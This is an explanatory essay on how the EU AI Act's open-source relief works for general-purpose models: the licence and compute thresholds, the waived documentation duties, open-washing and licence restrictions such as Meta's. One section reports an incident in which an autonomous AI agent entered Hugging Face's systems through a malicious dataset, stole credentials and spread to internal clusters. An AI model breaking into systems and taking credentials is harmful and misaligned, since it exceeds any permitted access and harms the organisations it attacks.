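# Whether EU open-source relief should turn on licensing, compute scale or marginal risk

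## What does the EU relieve open-source models of, and where is the line now?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the models underneath those products. A short provision in that chapter lets open-source developers skip some of the paperwork if they give their model away on free terms. They lose this relief if their model counts as posing "systemic risk", a status that depends mostly on how much computation went into training it.

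### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine what the model does, until it produces good output. Anyone who has the trained weights can therefore run the model on their own machines and change its behaviour by training it further.

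A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights publicly for anyone to download, rather than keeping them on its own servers and selling access. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in any strict sense, because its licence may forbid commercial use, and the developer may publish nothing about the training data or the code.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model presumably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much compute is typical for a model with a billion weights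 and a large training set. The figure is a rule of thumb, so a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher.

The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free release still counts as placing on the market if it is made in the course of a commercial activity. When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that hosts the repository. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who adapts an open-weight model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

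### Three duties go, two stay

Article 53(1) lists the duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current wording. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested and how it scored, and on request give this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also prepare separate information for downstream providers, the businesses that build the model into their products and need to know its capabilities and limits to meet their own obligations. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

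The relief waives only these three duties. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the first requires a file covering the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption, which the provider must keep up to date for as long as the model is in circulation.

Two duties apply whatever the licence. Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. The European Commission explains that openness does not replace either duty because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. Providers with the relief need not prepare a technical file in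 advance, but they must still cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), and the AI Office can question them.

The official reasons for the relief are in recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles. The first is that openly licensed models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. The second is that a model is highly transparent if its weights are public along with information on its architecture and use, so requiring the same information to be documented for the authorities would add little. This second reason is a factual claim about what a release reveals, and it may be true of only some releases.

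A provider has to meet three conditions to get the relief:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The provider must not monetise that access.
- The weights must be public, together with information on the model's architecture and usage.

Article 53(2) itself contains only the licence and publication conditions. The Commission takes the bar on monetisation from recital 103 and reads it broadly. A provider loses the relief if it offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, requires users to buy a support contract, or hosts the model only on a site that charges for access or carries paid advertising. It also loses the relief if it demands users' personal data in return for access, with a narrow exception for security. A provider can sell optional extras, including a premium version with more advanced features, and keep the relief for the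 free version. The Commission also rules out most licence restrictions but tolerates some that concern safety.

### What systemic-risk status changes

The Act's top class of general-purpose models is those with systemic risk, meaning large risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure to a legal standard, the Commission presumes under Article 51(2) that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

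Once a model is in this class, the relief is gone. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse a provider from its obligations when the model presents a systemic risk. The three waived duties come back, and a much heavier set comes with them. According to the European Commission, the provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse. (Protection against theft is an odd thing to ask for weights that anyone can download, at least after release.)

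| Duty | No relief, no systemic risk | Relief | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

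So the law draws two lines. The first depends on the licence, and a provider whose licence qualifies is exempt from three administrative duties. The second depends mostly on compute, and every provider above it, open or closed, has to deal with large-scale risk. A provider that crosses the second line also loses the exemption it had under the first, which is probably why people talk about "the exemption" as if there were only one line.

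As a result, people often talk past each other. No licence excuses anyone from the risk duties, so a safety advocate who calls the exemption a loophole for dangerous models is objecting to the wrong rule. A dangerous open-weight model escapes those duties if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it, and a closed model in the same position escapes too. The best open models do lose the exemption, as a developer might object, but they lose only relief from producing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. The main burden on the developer is the risk duties, which its closed competitors owe as well. Complaints about open-washing, where a company calls a model open source while holding back rights or components, concern the licence line, not compute.

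### How the compromise came about

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained none of this. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, and the Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to europeansources.info. ChatGPT had appeared a week before the Council settled its position, and by the time the Parliament did, powerful general models were the most contested part of the legislation.

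The Parliament wanted binding duties on all of what it then called "foundation models", expressly including those under free and open-source licences. Open-source groups, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Creative Commons, objected in a joint paper in July 2023 that asked for lighter and more proportionate rules for open development. Stronger opposition came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. France had a national champion to consider in Mistral, which had released open-weight models, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

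The negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023 that set two tiers of duties. All general-purpose models got modest transparency duties, and a small top tier, identified at first by training compute, also got duties on risk. Open-source providers won relief from some of the lower tier's duties but none of the upper tier's. The last rounds of talks were private, so the motive behind any single clause is partly guesswork, but the result looks like a trade. Those who wanted room for open development got an exemption based on the licence, in exchange for binding rules on the most powerful models that apply regardless of licence.

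### Where things stand in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads "free and open-source" more broadly than the Commission does risks enforcement action.

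In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postpones the rules for high-risk systems and simplifies much else. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so the duties waived for open-source models, the conditions for the relief and the presumption at 10^25 FLOP all stay the same. Its only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models is to Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance.

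The EU can change the compute threshold more easily than the open-source relief. Under the amended Article 97, the Commission keeps its power to adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, extendable by another three. This power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes it. It does not cover the relief in Article 53(2), which the EU could change only by legislating again. The Commission can still revise its guidelines, including its interpretation of what a free and open-source licence is, subject to the Court's rulings.

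Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to the news site Euractiv without naming the companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

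*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the letters went to more than thirty recipients and describes two parallel tracks. One concerned the safety of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at providers who had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary. The blog is a weak source for the number. If its description of the second track is right, that track matters for open-source developers, because the copyright policy and the training summary are the duties that the relief leaves in place.

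The public statements since then have mostly been about closed models. When asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents had happened and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It is still unclear how hard the AI Office will press open-weight providers.

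### Three tests and four yardsticks

Three tests are serious candidates for deciding who should get the relief. A licence test depends on the rights the licence grants and on what the provider publishes with the model. A compute test depends on how much computation went into training. A marginal-risk test depends on how much risk the release adds to a stated baseline, such as the models people can already download, closed models, or a web search. The EU currently grants the relief through a licence test and withdraws it mostly through a compute test, and marginal risk is not a criterion in Article 53(2).

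Whether the test is licensing, compute scale or marginal risk, it should fit the purpose of the relief. But the EU grants and withdraws the relief for different reasons. It grants it because open models help research and because openness is supposed to supply the information that the documents would otherwise contain. It withdraws the relief because some models are dangerous. A test may therefore serve one of these aims well and be useless for the other.

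A provider also needs to know whether it qualifies for relief before release, and preferably before paying for training. Under a licensing test, it can know from the start because it chooses its own licence. A compute test is nearly as predictable, since developers budget for compute in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Marginal risk is harder to predict because it depends partly on other developers, and a rival's release the week before can change the baseline.

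Tests based on licensing, compute or marginal risk can all be gamed. A company can quickly rewrite a licence. Compute use is harder to fake than to misreport, and for now the rules depend heavily on what providers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that want the rules on frontier AI fully enforced, complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use. In a marginal-risk assessment, whoever chooses the baseline largely determines the result.

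The last criterion is how much harm a wrong decision does in each direction. If the AI Office wrongly refuses the relief to a small developer, that developer has to write documents and perhaps pay for a representative, and some may decide to stay out of the European market. If it wrongly grants the relief, the AI Office has no technical file ready when it wants one, and downstream companies know less about what they are building on. Neither mistake is catastrophic, but mistakes about systemic-risk status do far more harm. If a harmless model falls above the 10^25 threshold, its provider must carry out a full programme of evaluation and risk reduction, which a university group may be unable to afford. If a dangerous model falls below it, the model reaches the public without any assessment that the Act would have required, and if it is open-weight, a later recall order will not reach the copies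 that people have already downloaded.

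## Does releasing a model openly do the work of the duties that are waived?

The relief has two official justifications. The first is that open models help research and growth. If they do, the EU has a reason to encourage them even if outsiders never learn how the developer trained them. The second is that open release provides transparency, which can justify the relief only if publication duplicates the waived documents. This is easier to check, because the EU has published lists of what those documents must contain.

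### What an open release has to include

*Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, on ai-act-law.eu, states that open models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights and information on their architecture and usage are public. This wording treats open models as transparent without quite claiming that they are. The listed items do not cover the training process, the data or energy use.

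The drafters kept the requirement for a public summary of training data to address part of this gap. But the relief still waives the technical file, which covers the data in more depth.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider seeking open-source relief must publish usage information that covers at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A developer who uploads weights with no explanation does not qualify.

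The public would not have seen the waived documents anyway, because Article 53(7), in the European Commission's current text, requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. So researchers and the public lose nothing directly from the relief, and they get far more from downloadable weights than from a closed provider's confidential file. But the AI Office and the businesses that build on the model could lose information they would otherwise receive.

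### The waived documents, item by item

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* has the contents of the technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* has the list for downstream businesses. The *Model Documentation Form*, a template from the EU's voluntary code of practice, turns both lists into boxes to fill in and marks who receives each answer. The table compares the main items with what an outsider can learn from the weights and from a model card, the description that developers often post next to a model.

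| Waived item | From the weights | From a good model card | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Nearly everything | A readable explanation | Reasons for the design |
| Training process | Very little | Main stages and methods | The full recipe and the reasons for it |
| Training data | Fragments the model has memorised | Rough size, languages, broad sources | Exact sources, filtering, checks for illegal or biased material |
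| Compute and energy | Number of weights | Amount of data, chips, hours, energy | Any figure the developer leaves out |
| Test results | Anyone can run new tests | The developer's own scores | Test records, overlap between training data and test questions |
| Limits | Anyone can look for them | Known weaknesses | Weaknesses the developer found and did not publish |
| Integration instructions | File formats, input size | Software, hardware, settings | Little |

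The developers' case is strongest for integration instructions. Almost nobody would use a model without them, and the relief already requires the provider to publish them. The form's fields for integration, required hardware and required software go only to downstream businesses, so the AI Office loses no information when they are waived.

An open release can be a better way to learn a model's limits than documentation. A hospital that wants to know whether a model misreads clinical notes can download it and test it on its own notes without sending them to anyone. With a closed model, the hospital would have to rely partly on the provider's description or send data to the provider's servers. But testing takes time and skill, and a small company might learn more from one honest paragraph about the failures the developer saw.

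Article 53(1)(a) requires test results, but Annex XI puts the detailed description of evaluation methods and results in a separate section for models with systemic risk, and the form has no field for test scores. A closed provider below the 10^25 threshold could therefore complete the whole form and still provide less information about testing than an open developer with a decent model card.

A more serious problem with published scores is that the test questions may have been in the training data, so a high score may only show that the model has seen the answers. Outsiders need information about the data to check this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, open and closed, and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between test questions and training data. The waived file would not necessarily help, since neither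 Annex XI nor the form has an explicit item for this overlap.

Releasing a model's weights does not replace documentation of its training process, because nobody can reliably reconstruct from the weights how the model was trained. The form recommends 400 words on the stages of training and another 200 on why the developer made its main choices, and both go only to the authorities. An open developer can publish all of this, but does not have to do so to qualify for the relief.

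The same goes for data. The form recommends 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected its data, and 400 on what it did to detect unsuitable sources, such as child sexual abuse material or unlawfully processed personal data. Downstream businesses would also learn where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it. Open developers must still publish a training summary, which covers some of this in less detail.

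An outsider can sometimes estimate training compute from the number of weights, which is visible in the release, and the amount of training data, if the developer discloses it. Estimating energy use also requires a guess about the chips. Neither estimate can be made this way without the amount of data, and developers can stop publishing such figures at any time. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024. In 2025, when its flagship model was open-weight, it disclosed neither.

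### Open developers vary enormously

The rest of the index points the same way. Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 indicators, from data sources to whistleblower protection. Two companies with open-weight flagships, IBM and AI21, averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The scores imply an average of about 35 for the eight closed developers, so three of the most influential open developers in the world disclosed less than the average closed one. (Writer, an unusually forthcoming closed company, pulls the closed average up.)

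The index is only a rough proxy for the waived documents, because many of its indicators go well beyond the EU's lists. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with a rule that treats every qualifying open release as highly transparent. Releasing weights clearly did not by itself earn IBM its score of 95, the highest in the index's history.

The index also provides a rough test of whether asking companies for documents works. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a standard report, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was trivial, such as a clarification that a company used no human data labour. But the result suggests that asking developers to fill in a form can get them to publish facts they would not otherwise have bothered to publish, even without a legal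 duty.

### What open weights are good for

The research-and-growth reason depends on what people do with open models, so none of this affects it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. The paper's 25 authors include academics and staff at Hugging Face, GitHub, Meta and Mozilla, which all have some stake in openness. They claim five benefits and are fairly candid about the limits of each.

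One benefit of open release is that anyone with the weights can change how a model behaves, including what it refuses to do, which the developer of a closed model decides alone. Kapoor and colleagues also expect more innovation, because a company can adapt an open model to its own confidential data on its own machines. They concede that open developers usually do not see how people use their models and so lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve theirs.

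Open weights should also increase competition among businesses that build on models and reduce the danger that thousands of products share one model's faults. They probably won't increase competition in the market for chips and computing power, which a few suppliers dominate.

Open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings and repeat experiments on a model that a closed developer would have retired. They also allow work that a closed model's safety filters would block, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusively. But researchers also need the training data to tell whether a model amplified a bias that the data already contained. Kapoor and colleagues support the science benefit with examples but do not measure how much research would have been impossible without open weights, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

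On transparency, the last benefit, the paper undercuts recital 102. Kapoor and colleagues write that releasing weights makes outside scrutiny possible but does not guarantee it. Nor does it guarantee openness about data sources, labour, energy or the model's effects once people use it. Much of this information belongs in the technical documentation that the relief waives.

A more recent statement of the case is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August 2026, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper and keep customers from being locked into one provider, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control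 the weights after release and altered copies are hard to trace.

The letter was aimed at US policymakers. Fortune (2026) describes it as part of a fight over a possible US ban, at a time when American companies were lobbying to keep Chinese models available. An argument against banning open models has little bearing on whether their developers should keep a technical file. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from outside the industry, is slightly more relevant because it warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. Without the relief, though, the EU would require the same documents from both, which would penalise open developers only in that those giving their models away have less revenue to pay for the documents.

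### When Hugging Face needed an open model

At least one good example supports the claim about cyberdefence. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models and datasets. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not know at the time which model powered the agent. The Record later described the incident as an intrusion by an OpenAI agent.

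Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial models over the internet. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers. It reports doing in hours what would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

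This is one incident, reported by a company whose business depends on open models, and attackers can also use models without filters. Hugging Face itself adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But it shows in practice two advantages that Kapoor and colleagues had described in theory, since users of open models can control the model's behaviour and keep sensitive data in-house.

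It also shows that a model can be useful even when its developer is not transparent. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, which did not respond when Wan and colleagues contacted it for their index. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and knowing how Zhipu had trained the model would have made little difference that weekend.

### Would developers stop publishing?

A sharper objection to the relief is that it waives the documents that would show how open a release is. The documentation form has a field for everything the provider makes available besides the weights, such as training data, training code and evaluation code, along with the licence for each. The AI Office and downstream businesses would both receive this list, but a provider that claims the relief doesn't have to write it.

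This objection is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can check whether a repository contains the training code, and most of the conditions for the relief are visible from outside too. The objection is stronger where outsiders cannot check. If a developer publishes only weights and a vague sentence about "web data", the missing file is the only place where it would have had to be specific. If the developer publishes its full data and code, the file would mostly repeat what is already public.

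The usual reply is that small and volunteer developers would rather not publish at all than take on legal paperwork. This worry is reasonable, because owing a document to a regulator that can issue fines is different from writing a model card voluntarily. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories without the relief must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years and normally answer downstream businesses' requests for further information within 14 days. A group of volunteers that finished its model two years ago and has since stopped working together would struggle to do this.

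However, the form's recommended lengths add up to only about 3,000 words, plus some figures and tick-boxes. Osborne (2025) notes in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a Linux Foundation Europe guide, that model cards and similar practices are already common among open-source developers. If so, developers have already done much of the writing, which weakens the claim that the duty would drive people away.

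The duties also cover fewer volunteers than the reply suggests, since they rarely reach people who adapt existing models or train their own with less than 10^23 FLOP. An Nvidia A100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 220,000 hours to reach that figure, costing about $400,000 at the 2024 rental price that Kapoor and colleagues use. Newer chips lower the cost, but probably not enough for writing 3,000 words to be the obstacle. The exceptions are groups with donated computing time and no money for administration, such as some university projects.

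The main weakness of the research-and-growth reason is that it treats the benefits of open weights in general as benefits of the relief. Hugging Face could have used GLM-5.2 in the same way if Zhipu had also written a technical file. The relief adds benefits only through models that developers would otherwise have kept closed or withheld from Europe, and neither Kapoor and colleagues nor the letter's signatories estimate how many there are.

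### How much of the relief the transparency argument supports

The transparency argument justifies waiving the documentation for downstream businesses, except on the origin and cleaning of the training data, because a provider has to publish nearly the same information to qualify for the relief. It also justifies waiving the parts of the technical file on architecture, size and basic use, but not the parts on the training process, data, compute and energy, unless the developer has published those facts too. The EU could make publishing them a condition of the relief, which would require little extra work from developers like IBM.

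Publishing a model's weights does not give the AI Office anyone in Europe to contact, so transparency cannot justify waiving the duty to appoint an EU representative. The case for waiving it has to rest on cost. For a volunteer group outside the EU, paying for a representative may well be a bigger deterrent than filling in the form.

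## Do restrictive licences still gain the relief?

Restrictive licences mostly do not gain the relief, at least on paper. Since July 2025 the Commission has taken the view that a licence with a user limit or a ban on commercial use is not free and open-source. But a developer can keep its training data secret and still qualify, as long as the licence on the weights is permissive.

Critics call both practices open-washing, which muddles the argument. Some object that companies say "open source" while restricting what people may do with a model. Others object that companies give away every right to the weights and hide how they made them. The Commission has largely answered the complaint about restrictive licences and has barely touched the one about secret data. (Neither matters for a model with systemic risk, which loses the relief whatever its licence.)

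### The study behind the worry

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, linked open-washing to the AI Act in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), while the Act was still a draft. They feared that once the law rewarded "open source", every company would want the label, and that the easiest way to get it would be to put an open licence on the weights, which are the hardest part of a model to interpret.

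They split openness into 14 dimensions:

- **Availability (5):** training code, plus the data and the weights for both the base model and the fine-tuned version that people actually use.
- **Documentation (6):** code documentation, architecture, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card and datasheet.
- **Access (3):** a packaged software release, an online interface for programmers, and the licence.

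A model gets one point on each dimension if it is open, half a point if it is partly open and nothing if it is closed. Every judgement links to public evidence. The researchers scored 40 text generators and six image generators billed as open, with ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed comparisons.

Their worked example compares two models whose developers called them open source, BLOOMZ from the research collaboration BigScience and Llama 2 from Meta. BigScience published its training code, documented its data in detail and had several papers peer-reviewed. Meta published only the scripts for running Llama 2, asked people to fill in a form to get the weights, and described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

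A few systems, including BLOOMZ and the Allen Institute's OLMo, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third offered weights and little else. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral were all in the lower ranks.

The number of models that count as open depends heavily on the measure used. Almost half of the text generators look open if open weights are enough, but only a handful do if the developer must also share the data used to turn a raw model into a chatbot. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby for whichever measure was easiest to meet, such as a decision based on the licence. The relief in the final Act is close to a licence-based test.

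An obvious weakness of the researchers' scoring is that it weights all 14 dimensions equally, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the complete training data. That may suit scientists, but a regulator would probably care much more about the data. The researchers accept that other weightings are possible.

### Where the models rank now

The project has since grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which ranked 123 models in its version of 27 August 2026. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university group, comes first, followed by Apertus, a Swiss public model, then BLOOMZ and OLMo. Better-known models rank much lower, with OpenAI's gpt-oss 61st, DeepSeek V3.2 74th, Kimi K2.5 82nd, Llama 4 86th and Mistral Large 3 96th.

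The exact positions mean little, because Mistral's model is one of twelve consecutive models listed in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that they all have the same score. The gap between the top and the middle is real, though. On the European Open Source AI Index's predecessor, which the team no longer updates, OLMo 7B Instruct scored 12.5 out of 14 and BLOOMZ scored 12.

Mistral Large 3 shows most clearly how far a licence and an openness score can diverge. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, about as permissive as licences get. The entry also records no information on pretraining or fine-tuning data, no training code and no preprint. (It isn't flawless, since its link to the model card leads to another company's model.)

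On the day of the release, 2 December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open-washing by blurring "open-weight" with "open-source" and drawing attention away from projects like Apertus that do publish their data. Liesenfeld also pointed out that Mistral had recently signed a letter championing open data. Mistral has at least been frank about not disclosing its own. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The dispute is over whether a model with undisclosed training data should be called open-source.

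A regulator couldn't settle the question by adopting an index, because the indexes give different results. IBM had the highest score ever in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, but its Granite model ranks 71st in the European index. This is probably because Wan and colleagues give credit for explaining how a model was built, while the European index gives more weight to releasing the components.

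*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found that users of a Reddit forum for running models on their own machines judge openness by what they can do with a release, above all with its weights. The paper calls for critics to be more precise about what counts as open-washing, but it doesn't excuse misuse of the term "open source". The finding about users supports the research-and-growth reason for the relief, but not the transparency reason.

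### Did the Act give companies a reason to say "open source"?

The Act may have encouraged Meta to call Llama open source. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, used a language model to help read the Act and checked the key passages. The Act describes what an open-source licence must allow, but it names no approved licences and doesn't use the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long certified software licences. A company could therefore hope to qualify with a licence that the OSI rejects. Willison, a software developer and not a lawyer, found it credible that this was part of Meta's motive.

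The Act may have given Meta a reason to keep calling its models open source, but it can't explain why Meta started misusing the term. Willison added in an update that the analyst Steve O'Grady objected that Meta had been doing so since at least 2017, when it put a custom licence on its programming library React. Meta also called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a month after the Parliament had voted for a text that expressly put duties on open-source foundation models.

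Thirty-one members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the left, also expressed concern in a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen on 10 April 2025. They included Brando Benifei, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the Act. The OSI hosts the letter under the title *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), and it is often mistaken for the OSI's own.

The signatories objected to Meta's restrictions on users and to large companies withholding code and information about training data, which makes it hard for small businesses to judge the risks of what they build on. They asked the Commission to state that such systems are not open source under the Act. Three months later, the Commission did so for systems that restrict users in this way.

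### The four rights

In paragraphs 76 to 84 of its guidelines, the European Commission starts from four rights named in recital 102. A licence that lacks any of them does not qualify for the relief.

*Access* means anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify its users' identities for safety or security reasons, but it may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. *Use* means the provider will not charge for use of the model or use its intellectual property rights to restrict it. *Modification* means anyone can alter the model freely. *Distribution* means people can pass on the original or their own version, usually on condition that they credit the authors and keep the copyright notice. A licence may also require them to share on the same or comparable terms, as some traditional open-source licences do.

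The European Commission then gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a restriction that starts above a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A licence that makes businesses or large users pay would fail twice, since it also breaks the bar on monetisation.

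This makes the test fairly predictable. A developer can tell in advance that a standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 qualifies for the relief and that one banning commercial use does not. The doubtful cases are licences that forbid dangerous uses.

### Can a licence forbid dangerous uses?

Paragraph 80 suggests that restrictive licences can't gain the relief, because the Commission wants a licence to allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and sharing on the same terms. But in paragraph 84 it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users.

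Paragraph 84 is best read as an exception to paragraph 80, because otherwise it would have no effect. The limits of the exception are unclear, because the Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence but no example of a safety term that is allowed. A ban on using a model to make nerve agents would surely be allowed. A ban on all military use is a harder case. It concerns a domain with obvious security risks, but a defence ministry could fairly argue that it targets one category of user.

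BLOOMZ's weights come under a Responsible AI Licence, which, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse quote it, forbids people to "generate content without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine-generated". The clause applies to harmless text as well as election propaganda, so it is hard to present as a restriction on dangerous applications. Under a strict reading of the guidelines, BLOOMZ could fail to qualify as open source even though it is the third most open model in the European index, while the 96th could qualify. Responsible AI Licences were also common among the image generators in the 2024 study.

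Open-source purists would prefer no use restrictions in licences at all. In the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum discussion *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an OSI policy specialist in Brussels, who previously worked for the EU and takes responsibility for creating the Act's open-source exemption, argues that copying restrictions from the law into everyone's licence makes little sense. Such restrictions are also nearly unenforceable once people run the model on their own machines. The specialist was writing about the code of practice, whose first draft contained rules that the OSI considered impossible for open-source projects to meet. The third draft, of March 2025, made acceptable-use policies optional for every general-purpose model.

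The Commission allows safety terms but does not require them. This compromise is reasonable in principle, but, perversely, a cautious lawyer who wants to be sure of the relief will advise the developer to delete the safety terms and use plain Apache 2.0. It is unclear whether the deleted terms would have stopped anyone from misusing the model.

### Llama and Kimi

Meta's licences do not qualify for the relief. Under the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, a company with more than 700 million monthly users "must request a license from Meta", which Meta can refuse. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same threshold. The Commission gives almost exactly this restriction as an example of one that disqualifies a licence.

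The clause counts users only once, for the month before the model's release, so a start-up that builds on Llama and reaches a billion users later does not have to negotiate with Meta under it. The 31 politicians therefore overstated its reach when they wrote that it forces anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama to do so. It mainly excludes a few companies that are already enormous. The licence still fails the Commission's test, because the Commission requires the rights to be open to anyone.

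Llama 4's use policy withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies based there, according to a copy of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* in a public licence database. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. If Llama 4 qualified, the EU would be granting open-source relief for a licence that excludes European developers.

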